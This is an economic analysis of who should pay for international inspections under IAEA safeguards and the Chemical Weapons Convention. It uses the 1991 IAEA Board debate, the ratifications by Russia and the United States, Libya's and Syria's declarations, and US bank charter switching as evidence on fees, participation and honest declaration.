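In practice, nobody knows these values, and governments have a reason to hide them. Samuelson wrote that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). Suppose B pretends to care as little about A's plant as C does. The stated values then add up to €70,000 for the second inspection and €55,000 for the third, so the group buys only two, even though the third was worth having. B now pays €25,000 for each inspection. It gets €115,000 of real benefit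 for €50,000, a gain of €65,000, compared with €43,000 if it had been honest.

A scale based on national income removes this reason to lie, because B's share no longer depends on what it says about its fears. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) attaches a condition to Samuelson's rule, that the taxes paying for the public good should not distort people's choices. An income-based scale also meets this condition, because a government can't reduce its contribution by closing a useful reactor or leaving a site off its declaration.

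The drawback is that a party's income is a poor guide to how much it benefits from inspections. If C were rich and owed 60 per cent of the agency's €150,000 budget, it would pay €90,000 for inspections worth only €80,000 to it.

### The Board debate of June 1991

The IAEA's Board of Governors argued over these questions on 14 June 1991. The existing arrangement for sharing safeguards costs was due to expire at the end of 1992, and a working group had failed to agree on a replacement. The group's chairman, Mr Vettovaglia of Switzerland, told the Board that even its six very general principles had immediately drawn reservations, so he had put them aside.

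According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, Mr Laviña of the Philippines would not accept that all members had a duty to contribute unless the Board also accepted that states which "own, possess, or operate facilities are responsible for the financing of safeguards". He called this second principle irrefutable. The Philippines had built a nuclear power station at Bataan but had never started it up.

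Mr Loosch of Germany replied that safeguards, like nuclear safety, were in the interests of all countries, whether or not they ran nuclear plants. Mr McRae of Canada rejected the "dubious proposition" that only states with nuclear power benefited. Mr Katz of the United States said that every member gained from the security safeguards provided and should make "a real contribution" to the cost. Mr Fortakov of the Soviet Union added that countries could cooperate on civilian nuclear energy only if reliable safeguards kept that cooperation from spreading weapons. By that reasoning, even a country hoping to buy its first reactor benefits from inspections in other countries.

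Germany and Canada had large nuclear industries under full inspection, so the Philippine principle would have cost them money. The American position is harder to explain by self-interest. The United States had more power reactors than any other country, but inspectors visited very few of them. A charge on owners would have been expensive for it, but a charge for each inspection would have removed most of its bill, which was more than a quarter of the safeguards budget. Its support for sharing the cost suggests that it valued inspections in other countries.

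The Philippines may have taken its position sincerely or to get a smaller bill, and Samuelson's argument implies that other governments can't tell which. But Mr Laviña also warned that failure to settle the financing of safeguards might have "grave consequences somewhere in the world". That warning is hard to reconcile with charging only the owners of facilities, since the consequences could reach countries that had no facilities.

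Saudi Arabia's Mr Al-Taifi complained instead that his country paid its contribution in full despite having nothing under safeguards, and he wondered whether this was wise. Saudi Arabia paid almost as much as all the shielded countries together, although some of them had nuclear activities to inspect. He wanted the list of shielded countries to reflect their use of nuclear energy as well as their income.

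German figures from the same debate support his arithmetic. Countries without shielding paid a little under 95 per cent of the safeguards budget in 1976 and almost 99 per cent in 1990, so by then the 77 shielded countries together paid little more than 1 per cent. With a safeguards budget of about $57 million, Saudi Arabia would have paid roughly $600,000 and each shielded country less than $10,000 on average.

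However, Saudi Arabia benefited mainly from inspections in neighbouring Iraq. Iraq had fired missiles at Saudi cities earlier that year, and in July the Board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding work on enriching uranium. Few countries stood to gain more from effective inspections there. But the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared sites for years without finding the secret programme, so Saudi Arabia could reasonably have questioned what it was getting for its $600,000.

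Other members tried to shift the debate from who should pay to how the money should be used. Argentina and Brazil wanted inspectors to concentrate on the plants and materials that mattered most for weapons. The Philippines and Nigeria wanted to negotiate safeguards funding together with technical cooperation, the IAEA's help for countries using nuclear methods in energy, medicine and farming. Germany, Japan, Australia, the United States and the Soviet Union refused to link the two. The Board sent the chairman's report and a record of the debate to the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, without settling who should pay.

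### Ability to pay, equal standing and host costs

Mr Katz wanted members' shares to depend on their actual capacity to pay, with relief for economic reasons only. The United Nations tries to measure that capacity in its scale. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, lists a minimum rate of 0.001 per cent and a ceiling of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries. For a country at the minimum rate, a full share of the IAEA's safeguards bill for 2026 is about €1,700. Paying for a single €50,000 inspection would cost it as much as 29 years of such contributions. An inspected-party-pays rule would probably have to exempt such countries, and other members would then share the cost of inspecting them.

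One argument for collective funding rests on members' equal standing. Under Article IV of its Statute, the IAEA is based on "the sovereign equality of all its members", who must all fulfil their obligations in good faith (IAEA, 2026). When all members contribute to inspections, the inspectors work for all of them, and no government is their customer. Whether customers get gentler inspections is a separate question. Legal equality also doesn't require any particular way of dividing the bill, and members already pay very unequal amounts.

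NPT members have unequal duties, since only those without nuclear weapons must accept full safeguards. Charging for each inspection would make these states pay for the additional inspections they must accept. The difference in what states pay could be large, because much of the current growth in nuclear power is in the weapon states, where the IAEA has less to inspect, according to NTI's *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy Boom*. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, observes that China could keep building reactors without paying more, while Japan and South Korea would have to pay for inspections of theirs. He suggests basing any charge on the number and size of a country's nuclear plants, whether or not it has nuclear weapons.

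The costs of hosting inspections are probably the better argument for inspected states. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, each side bears its own expenses, so a country with many plants already spends more on verification than an equally rich country with none. If Belgium was right that hosts spend at least as much as the agency, they pay half or more of the total even without a charge for inspections. Host costs also preserve some of the incentive that supporters of charging want, because a government still saves money when it closes a site.

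Charging the inspected state also creates a practical problem. Shea notes that the IAEA is legally bound to apply safeguards under its agreements with states without nuclear weapons. If one of these states failed to pay for its inspections, the agency would still have to carry them out and find the money elsewhere.

Collective funding weakens the incentive to close a site that costs more to inspect than it is worth. For reactors, supporters can answer that the NPT protects peaceful nuclear energy and that no state joined the treaty to have fewer power stations. Findlay adds that people who see nuclear power as a way to limit carbon emissions would question penalising it. Neither answer applies to nerve gas, so the case for collective funding is stronger for civilian industry than for banned weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides inspection costs in roughly this way.

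### Findlay's case against shielding

Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, accepts that safeguards help to provide public goods and that all countries should share the cost fairly, but he complains that they don't. In 2013 the United States contributed €57.9 million to safeguards, about a third of the total, including €22.2 million in voluntary contributions. The IAEA spent almost nothing on inspections in the United States. Iran cost the agency about €12.1 million more than it contributed.

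Findlay calls such gaps inequities, which is doubtful if verification is, as he assumes, a public good. Where inspectors work would then be a poor guide to who benefits. The money spent in Iran, for example, bought assurance for Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States, among others.

His criticism of shielding is more convincing because it concerns ability to pay. The Board introduced shielding in 1971, after developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect an industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. By 2015 it was saving the shielded members €6.1 million a year. Ten countries saved €4.3 million of this, and China saved the most, at almost €1.8 million. The United States paid about €2 million extra. Saudi Arabia, which had complained in 1991 about paying in full, was by then one of the ten. Greece had lost its shielding in 2012 and could not regain it, even though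 its income had collapsed. Papua New Guinea, which joined the IAEA late, had never been shielded.

Findlay recommended ending shielding at once for all but the least developed countries, and wanted China to give it up voluntarily without waiting for the others. Ending it would have raised no extra money for inspections, since other members were already making up the difference. He therefore suggested that those members put the money they had been paying to cover the difference into a new emergency fund.

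The IAEA instead kept to a gradual timetable that members had already agreed to. According to the IAEA, most of the better-off shielded countries reached their full rates in 2019, and the group that includes China did so in 2024. The poorest group pays 88 per cent of its normal share in 2026 and should reach 100 per cent in the early 2030s. For a member of that group at the UN's minimum rate, shielding now saves about €200 a year.

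China's contribution has risen much more from economic growth, which has roughly quadrupled its UN rate since 2015, than from the end of shielding. The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that the United States and China together now account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget. China's share of the budget is about 20 per cent, so it owes more than €30 million a year for safeguards, many times what shielding ever saved it.

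Findlay also considered charging the users of nuclear energy. A levy of 0.015 US cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised $360 million from the world's reactors in 2014. But he found that nuclear electricity was a poor measure of who benefits. Germany and Britain were paying the IAEA too little if judged by how much of their own electricity came from nuclear power, but too much if judged by their share of the world's nuclear electricity. Australia has no nuclear power stations, but it benefits from inspections of its customers, which reassure it that the uranium it exports doesn't end up in bombs. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and would have owed nothing, even though inspectors still had to check them. Findlay left open a narrower charge for safeguards alone, but expected developing countries to see it as a tax on modern technology.

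The emergency fund was meant to make the IAEA more financially stable. When Findlay wrote, the agency's existing reserve, the Working Capital Fund, covered only about two weeks of regular spending. In 2026 members were considering a proposal to enlarge that reserve, and the European Union acknowledged the danger of repeatedly running low on cash. The reserve helps the agency keep operating when members pay late, but Findlay also wanted money set aside for nuclear emergencies.

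His largest proposal was a "grand budgetary bargain" that would move technical cooperation, nuclear security and the main activities donors now fund into the regular budget. All members would then share these costs, and donors would have less power to choose which work gets done. The main donor countries have long opposed including technical cooperation. They fear that developing countries would block increases for safeguards unless aid rose equally.

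As recently as July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on voluntary money. Verification is the largest programme, but it receives less than half of the operational budget. Findlay cites a leaked American cable from 2010 in which a French diplomat said developing countries accept safeguards in exchange for technical cooperation. If he was right, some of those countries value inspections at less than their share of the cost, and the aid makes up the difference. They may also be understating how much they value inspections to get more aid.

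## Whether charging keeps states from joining

A factory has to obey the environmental laws of the country it operates in, but a government can choose whether to join a treaty. If the inspection fees are too high, it can stay out and pay nothing, and then the inspectors have no right to visit. Economists use the term participation condition for the test that a deal has to pass before anyone will accept it. For a treaty with inspections, a government joins if:

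*S* + *T* > *F* + *H* + *L*

Here *S* is the value of the added security, *T* is the trade the government gains or avoids losing, *F* is what it pays the inspectorate, *H* is its host costs, and *L* is the damage from secrets inspectors might learn.

Each term is the difference between joining and staying out, so costs that the government would bear either way don't count. If it will destroy its nerve gas whether or not it joins, the cost of doing so doesn't affect the decision. If it will destroy the gas only if it joins, that cost belongs on the right-hand side too, and it may be far larger than *F*.

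### When a fee can tip the decision

The agency in the earlier examples spends €10 million a year on fixed costs and €50,000 on each inspection. A government with 40 sites is considering whether to join. Its share of the common budget would be 2 per cent. If it joins, the agency will inspect 100 sites a year in total. The government thinks the loss of secrecy would cost it €1 million a year.

| Yearly cost of joining | Collective funding | Inspected party pays |
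|---|---|---|
| Share of the common budget | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Fees for its own inspections | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| Host costs | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Lost secrecy | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Total | €2,100,000 | €4,000,000 |

The payment rule changes this government's decision only if membership is worth between €2.1 million and €4 million a year to it. If membership is worth €3 million, for example, the government joins under collective funding but stays out when the inspected party pays. It joins under either rule if membership is worth €10 million, and under neither if it is worth €1 million.

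Charging can also bring states in. A government with the same budget share and no sites would pay €300,000 under collective funding and €200,000 when the inspected party pays. If membership is worth €250,000 to it, it joins only when the inspected party pays. But the government with 40 sites weakens the treaty more by staying out, because it has sites to inspect.

Members could bring in one reluctant state by paying some of its fees, without changing the rule for everybody. In the example, the government would join if it received a little over €1 million a year, and the other members should pay this if its membership is worth more than that to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such an arrangement, since its Executive Council can decide that a possessor state need not pay the full cost of its inspections.

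A government that would join the treaty anyway still has good reason to claim that the fees are keeping it out, because someone may then offer to pay them.

### Eight states with chemical weapons

Eight members of the convention have declared chemical weapons stocks, so the possessor-pays rule applied to all eight. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) is the source for most of the dates below.

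| Possessor | Joined | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1994 | Acknowledged its weapons only in 2003 |
| India | Original member, 1997 | Accepted the charge from the start |
| South Korea | Original member, 1997 | Accepted the charge from the start |
| United States | April 1997 | Its own law already required destruction |
| Russia | November 1997 | Worried about costs and expected sanctions if it stayed out |
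| Libya | January 2004 | Was giving up its weapons programmes to improve relations with the West |
| Iraq | 2009 | Had a new government after the 2003 invasion |
| Syria | September 2013 | Faced a threat of American missile strikes |

India and South Korea knew what chemical weapons they held when they ratified, and the charging rule was already in the treaty text, so the charge evidently didn't keep them out. Albania's decision is weaker evidence because it joined without declaring its 16 tons of chemical weapons, so it had no inspection bill to consider at the time.

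An inspection fee probably could not have mattered much in the last three cases. Libya wanted an end to American sanctions. Iraq's remaining weapons lay in two bunkers that coalition aircraft had bombed in 1991, and the government that joined the treaty had not made them.

Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and nobody expected it to pay for the inspections. "That was part of the deal," an adviser to the head of the OPCW told Reuters, in a report Firstpost published as *OPCW has only one month's worth of money for Syrian nuclear disarmament* (2013). (The "nuclear" in the headline is a mistake.) By then, the OPCW had raised about €10 million from other governments for the inspections.

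Other countries also helped to pay for destruction in Albania and Russia.

### What worried the US Senate

The conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached to ratification give some idea of which costs American politicians cared about. One condition capped the country's assessed contribution to the common budget at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. But it let the president exceed the cap for up to ten years to pay the possessor charge, which covers the verification of American weapons and production facilities.

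If charging possessors had been the obstacle, one would expect the opposite. However, the ceiling was fairly generous, and the US assessed contribution was still only about €15 million in 2020.

Several other conditions dealt with secrecy. No sample that inspectors collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. If an OPCW official leaked an American company's secrets and the organisation didn't lift that person's immunity from prosecution, the United States would withhold half of its yearly contribution. The Senate was trying to reduce *L*, the damage from lost secrets, more than *F*.

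Opponents outside the Senate also had bigger complaints than the fee. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that nobody could properly verify the treaty or enforce it, and that it would burden American business. The last complaint concerns host costs rather than fees.

Destroying the American stockpile would cost billions of dollars, but most of that was not a cost of joining the treaty, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy the weapons by the end of 2004. The treaty's deadline was April 2007, so ratification gave the army more time.

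### Russia's ratification in 1997

Russia is the best test of the argument because it had the largest stockpile, very little money and a parliament that openly objected to the expense. The lower house, the Duma, refused to ratify the convention early in 1997. According to RFE/RL (1997), an American-funded broadcaster, the Duma said it doubted Russia could meet its financial obligations.

Most of this argument was about the $5 billion to $6 billion cost of destroying the weapons. In February, the upper house rejected a draft law on destruction because regional governors feared that the money would come out of their budgets. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Treaty Finally Sent To Duma* quotes Julian Perry-Robinson, a British specialist, as saying, "What it boils down to is who gets paid off." He thought that much of the expense would come from the hospitals, schools and warning systems that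 the governors wanted Moscow to build near the sites, rather than from destroying the weapons.

The government was short of money. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Ratifies CWC* (1997) reports that the government had set aside $86 million for destruction in 1998. At that rate, a $5.5 billion programme would have taken 64 years.

The Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* calls how much a state must pay for inspections on its territory "a primary concern for Russia". That seems odd if the fees were only about 1 per cent of the cost of destruction, as the earlier estimate of $5 million a year implies. One possible explanation is that most of the money for destruction would go to Russian workers and builders, while the fees would go to The Hague. A government short of foreign currency could well mind paying the fees more.

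However, Russia's behaviour suggests that the fees were not decisive. OPCW members were due to discuss these charges at a conference in the first week of December 1997. Russia ratified on 5 November, before it knew the result, and its membership took effect only on the conference's last day. The day after ratification, the foreign ministry's spokesperson said that the conference's decisions would affect Russia's "economic interests", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian CWC Ratification* (1997). If cost had been the main obstacle, the Duma could have waited another month to learn what the charges would be.

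Russia had also been slow to take up the cheaper option of mutual inspections under its 1990 agreement with the United States. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) noted that Russia had an "economic incentive to accept bilateral verification". Russia still had not agreed to a date for further talks on putting the agreement into effect. Saving on inspection fees was not enough to overcome its reasons for delay, whatever they were.

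President Boris Yeltsin argued for joining in a letter to the Duma, which the OPCW circulated to its members as *Address by the President of the Russian Federation to the State Duma* (1997). His reasoning is very close to the participation condition. He wrote that Russia would have to destroy its weapons even if it stayed out, but would have to do so alone and under economic sanctions. He argued that the losses from staying out "would far exceed the expenditure and the payments" Russia would make as a member.

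If Yeltsin was right that destruction was unavoidable, the $5 billion bill for it was not a reason to stay out of the convention. In that case, Russia had to weigh the inspection fees, host costs and loss of secrecy against the sanctions it risked by staying out and the foreign help it could get by joining. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and First Deputy Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov warned deputies that refusing to ratify could bring sanctions on Russia's chemical industry.

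Yeltsin also argued that Russia had to join the treaty to influence how it applied to Russia. He gave the timetable for destruction as an example, but the same argument applies to the charges. Unwelcome charges can therefore give a large country a reason to join and negotiate.

The Duma approved the convention by 288 votes to 75. Its ratification law referred to a pledge by Yeltsin's government that foreign aid would cover about 20 per cent of the cost of destruction, or $1.1 billion of a $5.5 billion programme. That aid would be more than 20 times what Russia would have paid in inspection fees over ten years at $5 million a year. The Arms Control Association's later article *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia* describes American willingness to help as a significant factor in persuading the Duma. The United States expected to spend almost $800 million on destroying the weapons at one site,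 Shchuch'ye.

The US Senate had foreseen that Russia might bluff. In one of its conditions, it stated that Russia must keep "a substantial stake" in paying for disarmament and told the president not to accept any attempt by Russia to make its ratification depend on American financial guarantees. Russia got a good deal of help anyway, and nobody can tell whether it would have ratified without that help.

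Lack of money delayed compliance rather than keeping states from joining. Russia had agreed to destroy all its chemical weapons by 2007, but *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the country finished in 2017. Some states that possessed chemical weapons were also late in reimbursing the OPCW for inspections. A government that can't afford its obligations may find it easier to join and fall behind than to stay out.

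### States outside the convention

All eight possessors on the list joined, so any state that the charge kept out would be among the non-members. In late 1997, these included Egypt, Iraq, Israel and Syria. Iraq and Syria have since joined, each after a war or the threat of one. The possessor-pays rule did not change during this time, although Syria knew that other governments would cover its costs.

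Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea never signed. Israel usually cites regional security, and Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays outside the NPT. Neither reason concerns the cost of inspections. These reasons could be incomplete, since a government would rather cite security than admit that it doesn't want to pay. But for a state that sees chemical weapons as protection against its neighbours, *S* may be negative, in which case it would not join even if inspections were free.

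The clearest warnings that cost would keep states from joining came from developing countries during the negotiations, and those warnings were about collective funding.

With only eight possessors, the effect of a fee can't be separated from the effects of wars, sanctions and alliances. The two largest had helped write the rule, so they had accepted it before they signed. The charge was also temporary, so the convention is weak evidence on whether a permanent charge on a civilian industry would keep states out.

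### American banks that choose their supervisor

Banking in the United States offers many more cases. A commercial bank can hold a national or state charter and can switch between them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises national banks and covers almost all of its budget from the fees they pay. State banks pay fees to their state's banking department. A federal supervisor also examines them but doesn't charge for it, so state banks usually pay less than national banks.

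*Miracle of the Market Place Applies to Regulators Too*, an older American Banker article, put the yearly cost for a bank with $10 billion in assets at about $1.4 million under a national charter and $600,000 under a typical state charter. The difference of about $800,000 is more than the entire cost of the state charter, but only 0.008 per cent of the bank's assets.

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, measured how banks responded to such differences between 1993 and 2012. He looked at banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets, for which fees matter most. Supervisors often charge badly run banks more, and those banks may want to leave for other reasons, so Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid if fees depended only on its size. He then used the jumps and bends in the fee schedules to separate the effect of fees from the effect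 of size.

He found that fees influence the choice. When the gap widened against national charters by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between banks), the share of national banks switching to a state charter each year rose from 1.59 to 2.22 per cent. A similar change in the other direction raised the share of state banks switching to a national charter from 0.26 to 0.89 per cent. The increase for national banks is large in relative terms, but about 978 of every 1,000 would still keep their charter in a given year.

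Banks also reacted mainly to the fees they were already paying. When Rezende entered the two supervisors' fees separately, he found no clear response to what a bank would pay after switching. His figures for state fees were rough, because he applied the 2013 schedules to every earlier year. But he had the OCC's actual schedules for each year, and state banks didn't clearly respond to those either. A government deciding whether to join a treaty is like a bank considering another supervisor's fees, so the study is better evidence that fees drive members out than that they deter new ones.

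*Charter Flips by National Banks*, an earlier study by the OCC economist Whalen (2002), followed 2,298 national banks from 1994 to 2001. Only 110 of them, or 4.8 per cent, switched to a state charter. Banks were more likely to switch if they faced strong local competition, took more risk by several measures or had poor ratings from their supervisors. Whalen didn't measure fees directly, but he found more switching in states where many banks had already left the national system, which could partly reflect cheaper state supervision.

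Recent events in California suggest the same thing. The state raised its fees after Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, its two largest payers, failed in 2023. By mid-2026, some of the 90 remaining state-chartered banks were considering a national charter, according to American Banker's *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters*. But only three had converted since 2019. One of them, Citizens Business Bank, wanted fewer regulators, and its chief executive said the difference in fees was "not material at all".

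Supervisors nevertheless act as if fees matter. The OCC is cutting its main rates by 25 per cent for 2027, and Newsroom America's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) reports that one aim is to encourage new entrants to the national system. The agency also had a growing surplus, which made the cut easy.

A bank that switches charters keeps much the same business under a different supervisor, so a small difference in fees can decide whether it switches. A state can't switch to another Chemical Weapons Convention with lower fees. If it stays out, it gives up the trade and security benefits of membership, which should make it less sensitive to fees than a bank. But it also saves the whole bill, rather than just the difference between two supervisors' fees. Fees are most likely to keep out a state that has many sites to inspect and little to gain from membership, especially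 if nobody is threatening it with sanctions.

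## Whether charging discourages full declarations

Inspectors spend most of their time at sites that governments have declared, so a fee for each declared site is in effect a fee for reporting it. A government can avoid the fee by not declaring a site, but it then risks getting caught.

### When a fee changes the decision

The fee (*F*), host costs (*H*) and damage from lost secrecy (*L*) are the same as in the decision to join, except that they now apply to a single site. If the government hides the site, *p* is the chance that someone discovers it in a given year, and *D* is the damage the government then suffers, such as sanctions or lost trade. A government that weighs only these costs declares the site if:

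*F* + *H* + *L* < *pD*

In the earlier example, declaring an eleventh site cost a member €25,000 under collective funding and €70,000 when the inspected party paid, including €20,000 in host costs. The table shows what the member would do if the eleventh site were a small laboratory, a large reactor or a secret weapons plant. Lost secrecy would cost it €100,000 for the laboratory or the reactor and €30 million for the weapons plant.

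| | Small laboratory | Large reactor | Secret weapons plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| Damage if discovered | €1 million | €20 million | €100 million |
| Expected cost of hiding | €150,000 | €18 million | €10 million |
| Cost of declaring, collective funding | €125,000 | €125,000 | €30,025,000 |
| Cost of declaring, inspected party pays | €170,000 | €170,000 | €30,070,000 |
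| Decision | Declares only under collective funding | Declares under both | Hides under both |

The fee changes the decision to declare only for the laboratory, where the other drawbacks of declaring are already nearly as great as the expected drawbacks of hiding. Nobody can hide a large reactor for long, and a government with a secret weapons plant has far more serious concerns than a €50,000 fee.

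The formula leaves out one cost of hiding a laboratory. A government caught with an undeclared laboratory would still have to open it to inspectors, so it would pay the €170,000 as well as losing €1 million. A 15 per cent chance of losing €1.17 million is an expected loss of €175,500, which is more than €170,000, so the government would declare the laboratory under either rule once this cost is included. With damage of €1 million, the fee changes the decision only if the chance of discovery is between about 11 and 14.5 per cent.

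Charges are therefore most likely to discourage governments from declaring minor sites, such as a disused warehouse or a small research building. Inspectors may never find these, and a government that gets caught can call the omission an oversight. One undeclared warehouse may not matter much by itself, but inspectors check declarations by seeing whether the quantities at different sites add up, which is harder when some sites are left out.

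### Why reporting should cost less than getting caught

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how an agency should treat people who report their own offences. In their model, the agency examines a fraction *p* of the population and imposes a penalty *s* on each offender it finds. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays a smaller penalty, *r*, and is not examined. Offenders confess if *r* is no more than *ps*, the expected penalty for keeping quiet.

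Suppose 200 out of 1,000 firms dump waste illegally. An agency examines one firm in ten, at €5,000 each, and fines offenders €100,000. Without confessions, it examines 100 firms, which costs €500,000. If it offers a €10,000 fine to firms that confess, all 200 offenders do so, and the agency examines only a tenth of the other 800, which costs €400,000. Dumping still costs a firm €10,000 on average, so the lower fine doesn't encourage more dumping.

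Kaplow and Shavell proved that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower cost. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a chance of a large fine.

A treaty declaration differs from a confession in the model in two ways. Most declared sites are legal, so members have no reason to deter governments from owning them. A declaration also leads to an inspection, whereas a confession avoids one. Declarations therefore save money on searching for hidden sites, but the visits to declared sites still cost money.

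The condition that *r* must not exceed *ps* still applies and limits what a treaty can charge. By the simpler formula, the government with the laboratory will accept a fee of up to *pD* − *H* − *L*, which is €30,000. The agency could recover that much of its €50,000 cost, but would lose the declaration if it charged more. If the chance of discovery rose from 15 to 20 per cent, the limit would rise to €80,000 and the agency could charge the full cost. So an inspectorate that is good at finding hidden sites can charge more for declared ones without discouraging declarations.

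The limit can also be negative. If losing secrecy cost the government €140,000, it would hide the laboratory even if inspection were free, and other members would have to pay it at least €10,000 to declare the laboratory.

### Charges that do not depend on the declaration

The simplest remedy is to make *F* zero for each additional site. Members could charge each state a fixed sum, or base the charge on something others can observe without the state's help. This could be national income, which the UN scale uses, or the size of the country's nuclear power stations, which Findlay suggested and which are hard to hide. The government would then pay the same whether or not it declared its laboratory.

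A flat fee for every state with at least one declared site only partly solves the problem, because a government declaring its first site would owe the full fee. If the fee were €500,000 a year, the government would have a much stronger reason to hide that site than if it paid €50,000 per inspection. To avoid this, members would have to charge every state, including those that declare nothing.

These remedies also remove the incentive that supporters of charging wanted. A government can avoid a per-site fee by closing the site or by hiding it, and members want to encourage only closure. Where everyone already knows about a site, closing it is the only way to avoid the fee. Charging for each visit is therefore safer for large reactors and well-known weapons depots than for small laboratories.

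A treaty could also bill one state for sites that another reports, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some weapons left over from old wars.

### Old and abandoned chemical weapons

Under the convention, old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other state's consent. Article IV, which contains the possessor-pays rule, doesn't automatically apply to either kind, so members had to decide separately who would pay for inspecting them.

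OPCW's *Programme and Budget for 1998 and Working Capital Fund* (1997) delayed a decision on what possessors owed until the middle of 1998. That November, members settled the matter for ordinary stocks but sent the question of old and abandoned weapons back to the Executive Council, according to OPCW's *Report of the Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (1998).

*Costs of Verification under Articles IV and V* (1998), the OPCW's decision on ordinary stocks, specified in detail what the possessor would be charged. According to the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, members had argued about what counted as an inspector's salary. They agreed to divide an inspector's yearly pay by 365 rather than by the number of days worked. An inspector who earned €73,000 and worked 220 days would cost the OPCW about €332 per working day, but the possessor would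 pay only €200. For a storage site, the possessor would also pay two inspectors for three days of planning and two days of report writing.

The bill for a team of seven that spent five days at a depot would therefore cover 45 days of work, or €9,000 at €200 a day, before travel and other expenses. If counting another hundred shells there took one more day, the bill would rise by €1,400. Declaring more weapons at a known depot adds little to the bill, while declaring a second depot could double it.

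Members said they were looking at these costs with the aim of "reducing the financial burden of the inspected States Parties where possible". The decision doesn't mention any effect on declarations.

OPCW's *Costs of Inspections of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1999) set the rule for abandoned weapons in June of that year. If the weapons are not old, the state that abandoned them pays for all verification, including the first inspection. If they are also old, the OPCW pays for the initial inspections and any follow-up needed to check the information about them, and the abandoning state pays for later verification. The decision refers to the risk that the weapons pose to the convention's purpose, which probably explains the difference, since a shell too decayed to fire is dangerous to whoever digs it up but is not much of a military threat.

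This arrangement largely avoids the problem in the model. China can report a buried Japanese shell without paying for the inspection, and Japan can't avoid paying by staying silent if China reports the shell. The arrangement could tempt a government to blame its own old weapons on another country, so the OPCW's staff can investigate where the weapons came from and who left them.

The 1999 decision doesn't cover old weapons that nobody abandoned, such as a country's own shells from the First World War. At the same session, OPCW records show, members referred the cost of inspecting old weapons to a committee. The convention treats weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste once inspectors have confirmed their age, so they need little further verification. The sums were small. Of the 985 inspections the OPCW had carried out by June 2001, 34 were at sites with old weapons and 17 at sites with abandoned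 ones, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

### Late declarations in 1998

Many members missed the deadline for their first declarations. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that 34 had still not sent one in by 2 November 1998, when the convention had about 120 members. Others, including the United States, had sent incomplete ones. Fees did not cause the American delay, which happened because Congress had only just passed the law that allowed the government to collect the information from chemical companies.

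Only a few of the 34 states can have owned chemical weapons or former weapons plants, so most had no verification charge to avoid. However, the two that Disarmament Diplomacy named, Iran and Bosnia and Herzegovina, both later declared former production plants, which do incur a charge under the convention. Cost could have contributed to their delay, though Bosnia was recovering from a war and Iran had military secrets to protect.

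By June 2001 only three first declarations were missing, all from states that had recently joined. The rule for charging possessors had not changed in the meantime. Either the charges had not been delaying the other states' declarations, or pressure from fellow members was enough to overcome that effect.

### Libya's hidden shells

When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government reported several hundred artillery shells and a few aerial bombs that he had not declared, which together held a little over a tonne of mustard gas.

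Money is unlikely to explain why Libya left the shells undeclared. The OPCW expected to collect about €3.9 million from all possessors in 2004, so the bill for a small stock like Libya's must have been modest for an oil exporter. Inspectors checked the shells in early 2012 at Ruwagha, the desert depot that also held Libya's declared mustard gas. If the shells had been there since 2004, declaring them would have added perhaps a day or two to visits that Libya was already hosting.

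The hidden shells were ready to fire, whereas Libya had declared its mustard gas in bulk containers and its aerial bombs empty. Gaddafi may have wanted to keep a small usable reserve, or his officials may have lost track of the shells, but neither explanation involves inspection fees.

### Syria's declaration before and after Assad

When Syria joined in 2013, other governments paid for its inspections and gave more than €48 million to destroy its weapons. *F* was therefore close to zero, yet Syria's declaration was badly incomplete. By early 2025, the OPCW's staff had raised 26 problems with it and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

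President Bashar al-Assad's government had a military reason to hide weapons. In 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare, among other things, the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017. It didn't comply, and in April 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights recounts. That was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival. In the model's terms, Syria was hiding something like the weapons plant in the table, and free inspection made no difference to its decision to hide it.

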